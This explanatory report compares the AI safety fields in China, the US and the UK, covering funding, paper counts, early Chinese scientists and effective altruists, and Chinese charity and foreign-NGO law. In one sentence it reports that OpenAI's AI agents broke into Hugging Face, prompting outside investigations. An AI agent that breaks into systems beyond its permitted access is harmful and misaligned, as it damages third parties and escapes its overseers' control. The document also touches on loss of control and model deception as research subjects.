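# Why China has fewer AI safety nonprofits and less open debate about AI catastrophe than the US and UK

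## How the AI safety field differs between China, the US and the UK

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study why models behave as they do, and look for ways to keep them under human control. Others work on laws and company rules. In the United States and Britain, independent nonprofits funded by a few wealthy donors do much of this work, and people in the field openly debate whether AI could end in catastrophe. China has strong AI companies, a fast-growing body of technical safety research, and leaders who speak of the danger of losing control of AI. But it has almost no independent AI safety nonprofits, and the people who build its models seldom debate catastrophe in public.

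In AI safety, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. It can come from misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. It can also come from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Both concerns apply mostly to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. "AI safety" also covers more ordinary problems, such as a chatbot insulting its users, so a statistic on AI safety may include more than catastrophic risk.

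### The two meanings of anquan

AI safety is harder to distinguish from AI security in Chinese, because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, defines safety in English as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and security as stopping attackers from compromising AI systems. Where the context does not show which meaning is intended, Concordia's translators write "AI safety/security". ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, uses the same double rendering in the title of a 2025 report from a state-affiliated think tank.

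In politics, *anquan* also covers the security of the state and the Communist Party. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security (the ministry's Chinese name contains *anquan*), published an essay whose title, in one English translation, begins "Comprehensively Fortify the AI Security Barrier". Translating the word as "safety" would make the title sound like a call for protection against dangerous machines, rather than a call to shield the state from people who use AI against it. Chen's first concern was the state. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, he opens with hostile forces who use synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and warns that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

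The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. When China's president, Xi Jinping, says that AI must stay under human control, SCSP asks whose control he means. In *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast and spent two weeks in China in July 2026, discusses the cynical answer that "loss of control" is a polite name for loss of social control. Labenz finds that reading incomplete rather than wrong. A regulator's warning that September supports him. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews public AI services, flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that month. Chinese officials do sometimes mean what American researchers mean by "control", but readers can't tell when from the word alone.

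### Where the American and British field came from

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in the United States in 2000, when hardly any computer scientists took the idea of uncontrollable AI seriously. For years, groups like it depended on very few donors. Labenz describes a "permissionless" sector in which a few odd people persuade one rich patron and then pursue an unpopular idea for a decade, and says that essentially the entire Western field came out of it. This is slightly overstated, since universities also contributed, but the funding record supports the general picture.

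The largest funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. They started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made money from Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants as small as $5,000 to individuals and new projects. Effective altruism, a movement that began in Britain and the US and seeks the most effective ways to do good, supplied much of the early money and many of the early recruits.

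Donations to AI safety stayed modest for a long time. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, repeats a rough estimate that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, some 12% of everything it gave away. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone is half that total, so either it spent very little in earlier years or the estimate omits some grants. Either way, donors were funding the field before most governments had shown any interest. Britain held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, and China was among the countries that signed its declaration. Britain, the US and others then set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. China's self-described counterpart, a network called CnAISDA, followed in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

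By 2026 some of the nonprofits had become closely involved in major events in AI. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

### Staff and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best-known head count of the field. It estimates that full-time staff grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 400, 300 did technical research and 100 did policy, advocacy and similar work. One reader objected that the list omitted dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named. Nobody seems to have published a newer census. Grant money has since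 grown severalfold, so 1,100 is surely too low for late 2026.

Organisations are harder to count than people, because many do some safety work among other things. Grant counts give a rough idea of the scale. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, and Manifund, an open platform for small donations, made 234. Many of these went to individuals or to the same recipients, so they represent fewer than 460 organisations, but the number of people and groups partly funded by such grants must be well into the hundreds.

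The funder Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

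A wider view comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum digest of who gives what. These are its figures for the main funders:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
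| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Six smaller funders together | Various | about $30M | about $50M |

The columns add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder pays another. Many entries are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is double the amount it had moved by June. The bulletin gives a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient than Coefficient itself does, because the bulletin's compiler added up all the public grants from two funds. Despite these uncertainties, one couple's foundation still supplies more than half of the total. The tables do not separate Britain from the United States, and the same donors pay for work in both.

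These nonprofits are independent in that they do not answer to the AI companies or to a government, but their income increasingly rises and falls with the companies' share prices. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. Stan notes that this projection was conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic has since done. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value, given that its money comes from their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn who are probably heavily invested in AI themselves.

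No comparable table exists for China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarises an October 2026 essay by the writer Nick Corvino, who says independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Corvino gives no total. Chinese charities received donations worth 151 billion yuan (around $21 billion) in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research, but the national statistics don't show how much, if any, reached AI safety. They do show that China has large-scale giving, so a general lack of philanthropy cannot be the whole explanation. But companies gave 77% of the money and individuals only 22%, whereas the American field began with the private convictions of a few rich individuals.

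Most Chinese safety researchers draw salaries from established institutions. EconoTimes reports that Concordia's July 2026 survey of the field identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about one in ten papers. How much the universities and the lab spend on this work is unknown. Donors' accounts would not include professors' salaries or the use of university computers, so comparing grants alone makes the Chinese field look less well funded than it is.

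### Counting papers

China has changed most in its research output. Labenz's show notes, drawing on Concordia's database, describe a rise from a couple of frontier safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. The starting figure looks too low, since Concordia's own 2024 report gives an average of 6 a month for the middle of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Concordia later reported about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. By its figures, output grew nine- to tenfold in under three years.

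Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* counts papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", but only if they concern frontier models, meaning mainly large general models and AI for scientific research. It sorts them into four subjects: alignment; robustness, or how well a model withstands attack and disturbance; monitoring, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings; and wider problems such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. Interpretability barely appears in the 2024 figures, partly because researchers often do that work on small models, which the count excludes.

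Concordia identifies key groups by looking at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who have usually guided the research. A group makes the list if one of its members appears in one of those positions on at least three papers. The list fell from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024 because Concordia tightened its rule. The rise to 28 by 2026 is better evidence of growth, though it also assumes that the threshold stayed the same.

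Comparing such numbers with American or British ones is even riskier. Labenz guesses that the US and the rest of the English-speaking world produce from 50 to a few hundred papers a month, which would put the two sides "multiples apart, not orders of magnitude". China would already be level at the low end of that range and several times behind at the high end. The guess isn't based on Concordia's rules for counting papers, and any count of papers would miss much American and British work that appears only in blog posts.

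It is not always clear which papers count as Chinese. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on an index of AI research, puts the share of AI papers with authors at institutions in more than one country at 29.9%. Such a paper can count for China, the US, or both. Concordia's 2024 list also includes borderline cases, such as Microsoft's American-owned research laboratory in Asia and a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose safety researchers were working in the United States. Rankings of countries are therefore not very reliable, but the trend within Concordia's database can be trusted because the same people apply much the same rules each year.

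### What "thin" can mean

People who call the Chinese AI safety field thin may mean that it has few independent organisations, little money, little technical research or little open argument. By late 2026, it was no longer true that the field had little technical research. It still had few independent organisations, and Labenz looked for American-style nonprofits but found professors instead. As far as anyone can tell, people outside the big institutions had little money, but nobody knows whether the same was true inside them.

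Open argument is the hardest to judge. Labenz asked one Chinese professor, who had published widely on AI safety, whether colleagues traded "p(doom)" numbers over lunch, meaning personal estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster. The professor said they did not, and that they did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of runaway AI, which the professor called "too political". The professor then asked, with real curiosity, whether Americans did that. The story is telling, but it is a single account from an unnamed person. SCSP, looking from the outside, similarly finds that Chinese companies do real safety work but say little about it in public. This fits their disclosures, since nine leading developers published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

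Exceptions became more visible during 2026. In September a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes that AI may soon match his own skill at his specialty, that refusing to take part would change nothing because other companies would carry on, and that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also breaks off a passage about communism for fear that censors will block the post. This is open argument of a kind, though the translated passages are more about jobs and who will own the best AI than about people losing control of it.

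The official Chinese tone on loss of control has been calmer than in much American debate. According to an issue of Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that loss of control could happen with very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The mood may be shifting. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (1 December 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. At the end of 2026, it was still broadly true that China had little open debate about AI catastrophe, but this was much less certain than a year earlier.

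### France, Germany and Japan

Most countries may share China's shortage of AI safety nonprofits. France, Germany and Japan are good test cases because they are rich democracies with strong universities, and none of them restricts charities and foreign donations as China does. If each had only a handful of AI safety nonprofits, Chinese law and censorship would explain less than they seem to, and the United States and Britain would be the exceptions.

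Nobody appears to have counted the AI safety nonprofits in France, Germany or Japan, and the available evidence is indirect. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders. It places only one of them, Macroscopic in Switzerland, in continental Europe, and identifies none as French, German or Japanese. Official interest is plain, however, since France, Germany, Japan and China all have nominees on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs (Bengio (2026)). Governments can evidently take up the subject without pressure from a large domestic nonprofit sector.

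The US and Britain seem to be the exception, since their AI safety field grew from an unusual combination of technology fortunes and a particular philanthropic movement. But China also differs from countries such as France and Germany in how foreign donors can fund groups. A donor in California can send money to start a safety group in Paris or Berlin, but to start one in China, the donor would first have to register an office there or work through a Chinese partner and its bank account.

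## The first attempts to start an AI safety community in China, to 2023

The idea that AI might escape human control reached China in two ways. Some senior computer scientists learned of it from Western books and papers and began to write about it in Chinese. Effective altruists, many of them foreigners living in China or Chinese people who had studied abroad, introduced it as part of a larger programme. They hoped to build a community like those in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2023 several of the scientists were advising the government, while the effective altruists had a closed forum, a few translated books and very few jobs to offer.

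### Chinese scientists who took up AI risk

In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote an article about machines that could outthink people. He later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research lab. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay on Huang and two of his peers, the article saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" and predicted that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them. Huang was mostly hopeful, since a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than humans, but he admitted that it could turn out to be a devil.

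The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also wrote a long essay in 2018 that treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Jeffrey Ding presented it to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*, a title that refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Zhao wanted energy to be so plentiful that people and machines would not compete for it, and he wanted each AI to have a built-in bomb that would destroy it if it tried to rewrite its own program. He also wanted a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

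The most substantial early text was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The last two of its seven authors were Huang and Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Lab, another large research lab. The paper traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. It proposed assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. It also proposed that researchers constrain the AGI's basic values during development and that users guard against human misuse afterwards. The references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a standard American paper, so the group knew the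 Western literature.

The article warned that after an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI keeps improving itself, catastrophe would be the default result. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the article meandering and sometimes confused. One passage recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, but the next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and says that only a full emulation of the human brain would work. The article also uses "consciousness" both for a human-like way of learning, which it treats as desirable, and for the quality that lets a machine evade control. It is good evidence that prominent scientists had taken up the subject, but weaker evidence that they had a research programme.

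Gao's name on the article mattered more than its argument, because he sits on high-level advisory bodies and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). In September 2021, a few months after the article appeared, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Nobody has shown that the article led to these norms. Gao was not an alarmist, and in July 2024 he still described AGI as a distant possibility.

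Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, worried more about the systems of the day. In 2022 he told a conference that everyone had expected to lose control of robots once they approached human intelligence, but that people had already lost control of quite rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, and gave biased algorithms and deepfakes as examples. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop a "subjective consciousness". He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some commercial reason to stress the risks. Zhou Bowen, now director of the Shanghai AI Lab, says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but his public statements on safety came later. In them he mainly argues that safety work lags behind work on capabilities.

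Experts in China may not believe everything they say publicly, since they avoid contradicting the Party and some may want to look far-sighted. But most of these statements were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so the scientists are unlikely to have made them just to impress foreigners.

### The effective altruists hold back

Effective altruists were cautious about China from the start. In March 2018 Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* advised against spreading the movement's ideas widely in Chinese. Todd was a founder of 80,000 Hours, a British career-advice charity, and had lived in China for almost a year. He worried mainly about "lock-in", meaning that a bad first impression would last for years, and in China it might also attract censorship. The existing Chinese name for effective altruism, *youxiao lita zhuyi* (有效利他主义), implied a great deal of self-sacrifice,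 sounded foreign, and could pass for a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was almost the name of a computer game. Todd thought organisers should gather about 100 people through personal contacts before writing materials for them. He also suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote about universal concern in around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

Organisers largely followed this advice. Applicants to the Tianxia Forum, a closed online group, had to have spent about 20 hours learning about the ideas, and needed either fair Mandarin or a job with a strong China focus. The China & Global Priorities Group ran a six-week discussion course on AI and China in 2023, for which members compiled the *China x AI Reference List* (2025). In the recruiting notice *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn says that the growing circle of people helped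 get two books translated into Chinese: *The Precipice*, on threats to humanity's survival, and *Human Compatible*, by the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, on keeping AI under control. Huang endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's book, so the two routes sometimes overlapped.

Two other efforts went beyond reading groups. Brian Tse, a former J.P. Morgan banker, founded Concordia AI, which organised lectures and translations before it grew. Zhu Xiaohu started a small research group called CSAGI and translated into Chinese Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a paper on how civilisation might survive very dangerous inventions.

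### Lao Mein's assessment

In April 2023 the user Lao Mein posted a bleak account of these efforts, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the Western argument about AI risk has taken place. Some readers there had seen China's draft rules on AI as a sign that Beijing might sign a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein (2023) told them that they did not understand the country, and wrote that Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for more than five years, "and I see no field". A follow-up in May, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten were doing technical alignment work.

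Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself, arguing that Chinese people looked down on volunteering and thought it naive to give money to strangers. Lao Mein proposed paying researchers well and letting them tell their friends, and argued that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates "field-building" in Beijing.

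The evidence came from personal experience. Lao Mein had looked through the relevant forums and found that most users were expatriates or people living abroad and that most posts were in English. When Lao Mein raised AI risk with coworkers, they typically said that it sounded interesting and that they would consider moving if a company paid a lot for such work, then went back to their tasks. The figure of 10 to 20 was a "best guess", and neither post cited a survey or a Chinese newspaper.

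One commenter complained of "~0 evidence" and asked for links. Another, who had left China in 2015, said they knew many young Chinese people trying to do good, and that their recent interview on AI safety with the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had drawn over 100,000 views and only positive comments. A third said that about ten people had been doing the field-building, with far too little money and help, so the poor results did not show that the approach was hopeless. Lao Mein was also criticized for inconsistency, having written that Chinese elites think like engineers and take ideas seriously, but would treat an American warning about AI as if it were a religious prophecy. Lao Mein replied that Beijing listens mostly to Chinese experts, and that those experts did not yet think the problem was real.

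This reply doesn't account for Gao and Huang. Lao Mein had warned against reading much into a statement by someone at Peking University, saying that Chinese scientists know which phrases appeal to Western journals. But the 2021 article appeared in a Chinese journal, and a Chinese Academy of Engineering project funded it. Gao and Huang were the sort of experts Lao Mein thought Beijing would listen to.

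The head count is more plausible, provided it includes only people whose main job was AI safety. The 13 groups on Concordia's October 2023 list must have had more than 20 members between them, but many of them did safety research alongside other work. For example, Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies how AI models reach their decisions, told Sixth Tone for *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly for lack of funding.

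### Why the movement did not take root

Around 2020, a student in Oxford or the Bay Area could join an effective altruism society, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, win a small grant and end up at a nonprofit. Each of these steps was harder in China, for different reasons.

The best-documented student group was at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university. Arghya's *Retrospective case study of community building landscape* includes the founder's account. The group began in September 2022 and ran an eight-week course for two semesters, avoiding the movement's vocabulary in its advertisements. The final semester had 12 participants, who rated the course 9.6 out of 10 on average. Nine attended every meeting, about four took up a pledge to give to charity, and one was strongly considering a career in AI safety. But the committee that approves student clubs worried about foreign influence,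 especially the group's links to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the university pressed the group to merge with an existing club. Organisers also kept leaving for semesters abroad. Some participants offered to carry on, but Arghya doubted that they could explain the ideas without being misunderstood and advised them to reconsider. The group then paused indefinitely.

This is one founder's account of one unusual university, but it shows that official suspicion was only part of the problem. A group with local leaders who stayed might have survived. Some of the suspicion is easy to understand. An undated application form for the Horizon Fellowship, a similar course run by effective altruists in Hong Kong, listed "Authoritarianism and corruption" and "Human rights" among the causes students could pick as most pressing.

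According to Lao Mein, Zhu was paying for CSAGI out of his own pocket and could not navigate the Western grant system. Someone from the group confirmed in the comments that lack of funding was slowing its work. Lao Mein suspected that Western and Chinese effective altruists each assumed the other had already stepped in. Another group, which was anonymous, said in *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, its request for $70,000 on Manifund in about 2024, that most of its existing money came from wealthy individuals in China. But that money was for building a community of effective donors, and there is no sign of a Chinese patron who funded AI safety research as Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz did. The law on foreign NGOs, in force since 2017, made it hard for Western donors to fill the gap.

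**Career advice.** 80,000 Hours was interested in China mainly as a subject for its existing readers to study. Todd (2018), in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, recommended that effective altruists become China specialists, and the charity also promoted *The Schwarzman Scholarship*, which pays for a master's degree in Beijing. This produced people who could explain China to Americans but did much less for a machine learning student in Beijing. Better advice would not have helped such students much, because there were hardly any jobs to recommend. Fu told Sixth Tone that researchers "need to know that doing this research won't hold their careers back", and Lao Mein's coworkers had said much the same about pay. The shortage of paid work is the explanation with the most consistent support, since people who disagreed about Chinese culture agreed about this.

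One commenter on Lao Mein's second post thought that the language barrier explained almost everything. Later evidence counts against this. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on very advanced AI. Two of the essays, *AI 2027* and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably reached more than a million readers. About 85% of the pieces took no position on the essays, and the overall tone was serious and sympathetic. But the pieces tended to leave out what the essays said about China. Only 43% mentioned competition with the United States, a central theme of all four essays, and one near-complete translation of Amodei's essay omitted the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. Duff attributes these omissions mostly to writers and editors acting without direct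 orders from the state.

Duff's material dates from after ChatGPT, when interest in AI was far higher, so language may have mattered more in 2018. But the movement was partly responsible for the language barrier. A commenter in the forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China* says that Todd's caution delayed most translations for many years. Reaching millions of readers since then has not led to many Chinese nonprofits, which suggests that translation alone would not have done so earlier.

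**The word "altruism".** Lao Mein's cultural explanation is the hardest to test. Several commenters with experience of China agreed with it. Others pointed out that schools and the Party constantly praise contributing to the greater good, but Lao Mein answered that everyone regards this as play-acting. The enthusiasm at NYU Shanghai and the wealthy Chinese donors suggest that the ideas appeal to some people in China, though neither group is typical. Todd's complaint about the Chinese name offers a narrower explanation, that the label put people off more than the idea of doing good did. Under either explanation, Lao Mein's coworkers were willing to listen to arguments about AI, and tying those arguments to a foreign moral movement gave them an extra reason to stop listening.

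### What became of the groups and people

Todd later decided he had been too negative about expansion into smaller, culturally closer countries. He still preferred to start with a capable team of native speakers, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a Chinese programme, as an example. Sasha Cooper, who gave $40 to the anonymous group on Manifund, called Todd's original post "speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting". The group says it is building the locally adapted movement Todd had recommended, but it hides its members' identities and declines to publish details of its work. Arghya moved to New York. CSAGI's website was already offline when Lao Mein first posted. The China & Global Priorities Group was still updating its reading list in 2025.

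The scientists fared better, because they already had secure positions and did not need a movement. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and later said that the right answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. As BAAI's chairman he took part in the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, although BAAI has produced little safety research. In July 2024 Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Gao and Zhou among the guests. Concordia was the only organisation from the effective altruists' side to become prominent, and it did so by working with the scientists.

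## The law on charities and foreign money

Two laws govern how a new AI safety group in China could raise money. The Charity Law covers Chinese charities and their donors. The Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations, usually called the Overseas NGO Law, covers foreign nonprofits that work in mainland China or pay others to work there. Neither law mentions AI. Donors have some lawful ways to fund research on loss of control of AI, but nearly all of them go through an institution that the state already supervises.

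### How to found a nonprofit in China

A Chinese nonprofit takes one of three legal forms. A social association is a membership body, a social service organisation provides services with non-state money, and a foundation spends donated property on a public purpose. China had about 878,700 of these organisations at the end of 2024, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), and only 9,700 of them were foundations. The total is a poor guide to how many are independent, because government bodies set up many of the associations and foundations or keep close ties with them.

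A small research group would probably choose to be a social service organisation, since an association needs at least 50 individual or 30 institutional members. Either type normally needs a sponsor, or "professional supervisory unit", before it can register. The sponsor is usually a government department that works in the same field. For associations, Article 3 of the State Council's regulation on social groups requires the sponsor to examine and approve the group before the local civil affairs office, which registers charities, considers its application.

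The sponsor's job continues after registration. In *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a set of training slides from Sichuan province, Song Yongjun writes that the sponsor screens the founding of the group, reviews its Communist Party work and foreign activities, takes part in annual inspections, and supervises any closure. An official who agrees to sponsor a group therefore takes on years of work and may be blamed if the group causes trouble. The official has little to gain in return, especially if the group's main idea sounds like science fiction.

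Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) leaves the details of registration to the State Council, whose rules contain the sponsor requirement. The law's other terms look more favorable. Its list of charitable purposes includes science, education, and the prevention of pollution "and other public hazards", so a group that studies how to keep AI under control could plausibly qualify. The civil affairs office has 30 days to decide on an application and must explain a refusal in writing. A new charity may approach particular donors immediately and may apply after a year for permission to raise money from the public.

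In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs published a draft regulation that would have let four kinds of group, including science and technology associations, register without a separate sponsor, but the reform has stalled. ICNL reports that the ministry's legislative agenda of June 2026 does not mention the draft. The government revised the rules for social associations in March 2026, but the changes described in Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) concern the merger, debts and closure of existing organisations.

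Other recent changes have tightened supervision. The latest amendment to the Charity Law, in force since September 2024, puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Article 102 requires charities to complete approval and filing procedures when they accept foreign donations. Article 117 strips a charity of its registration if it carries out or funds activities that endanger national security or the public interest. Since January 2026, associations have had to report on their Party work and their sources of funding under annual inspection rules, and charities have had to publish the names of their founders and main donors under disclosure rules.

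For a long time, many groups avoided the rules for nonprofits by registering as businesses, attaching themselves to a university or not registering at all. ICNL cites estimates of between a few hundred thousand and a few million of these informal groups, depending on the definition. Many relied on foreign grants, which the Overseas NGO Law has made much harder to get.

### How the police supervise foreign nonprofits

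China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the Overseas NGO Law. Legislators passed it in April 2016 with one vote against and one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. The law took effect in January 2017 and moved supervision of foreign nonprofits from the civil affairs ministry to the police.

The law applies to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Article 9 lets them either register a representative office or file a "temporary activity" with the police through a Chinese partner, according to the bilingual text published by the online magazine ChinaFile. Groups that do neither may not work in the mainland or "entrust or finance" anyone there to work on their behalf, openly or covertly.

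Article 32 extends the ban to recipients. If a Chinese researcher knowingly accepts an unfiled grant, police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the researcher for up to ten days. The researcher, who lives in China, has more to lose than an American donor, for whom the worst likely outcome is a five-year ban from working there.

Foreign nonprofits may work in fields such as education, science, health, the environment and disaster relief. The police publish more detailed catalogues. The 2019 national edition had 8 fields, 65 sub-fields and 237 types of project, according to China Development Brief's *List of fields of activity and supervisory units for overseas NGOs*. The Beijing Public Security Bureau publishes a local version, which it last updated in 2024. A foundation interested in loss of control over AI would most naturally apply under science and technology.

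Article 5 bans foreign nonprofits from engaging in or funding political activity, but the law never defines "political". Research into why a model deceives its users looks like science, while a public campaign to make Chinese companies slow down would almost certainly count as politics. Much of what American AI safety nonprofits do falls between the two, such as briefing legislators, grading companies on their safety practices, and writing scenarios in which governments lose control of events. A cautious Chinese partner would probably avoid all three. For political activity, the police can detain those responsible for up to 15 days, and the ministry can put the organisation on a list of unwelcome groups. The police can also enter its offices, question its staff, copy its files and examine its bank accounts.

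Many foreign nonprofits still operate in China under the law. ChinaFile counted 611 representative offices in July 2022. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, gives 728 for March 2026 and reports that 62 organisations opened new offices in 2025, the most in five years. An earlier police report, summarised by China Development Brief, counted 4,018 temporary activities. The United States was among the main home countries of the groups with offices. The law therefore allows some foreign nonprofit work and blocks other work, and it is unclear whether it would allow a grant for work on loss of control of AI.

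### A $200,000 grant to a group in Beijing

Suppose an American foundation wants to give $200,000, about 1.4 million yuan, to a few researchers who have just started a group in Beijing to study loss of control over AI. The group has no legal registration and the foundation has no office in China, so both sides would break the law if the foundation simply wired the money.

The foundation could open a representative office, but it is unlikely to meet all the requirements for the sake of one $200,000 grant. It must have existed and done substantial work outside the mainland for at least two years, which would rule out some of the newest AI funders. It also needs its own sponsor, such as the China Association for Science and Technology, and most applications get stuck at this step. Morgan Lewis explains that the law is vague about what sponsors must do and by when, and that officials worry about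 liability for a foreign group's activities. If a sponsor agrees, the foundation has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Once open, the office must submit its plans and budget to the sponsor every December, follow Chinese accounting rules and pay a Chinese firm to audit its accounts.

Shanghai has made it easier for some foreign technology groups to find a sponsor. Since January 2026, the authorities in Lin-gang, a free-trade area in the city, have been able to sponsor these groups directly. They also offer subsidies and easier access to the international internet. An AI safety funder might have a better chance of registering there than anywhere else in China. But an office can operate only in the area named on its registration, so a Shanghai office would need permission to cover Beijing too.

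Even with an office and money in a Chinese bank account, the foundation would still have trouble funding the Beijing researchers while they were unregistered. ICNL reads the law as allowing foreign grants only to legally registered social organisations. The text is less explicit for foundations that have an office, but in a 2021 notice the government told companies, banks and public institutions to keep away from unregistered groups, so few would take the risk. The researchers would therefore need to register, which means they too would have to find a sponsor. The grant would then depend on two officials in different departments, either of whom could block it by failing to act.

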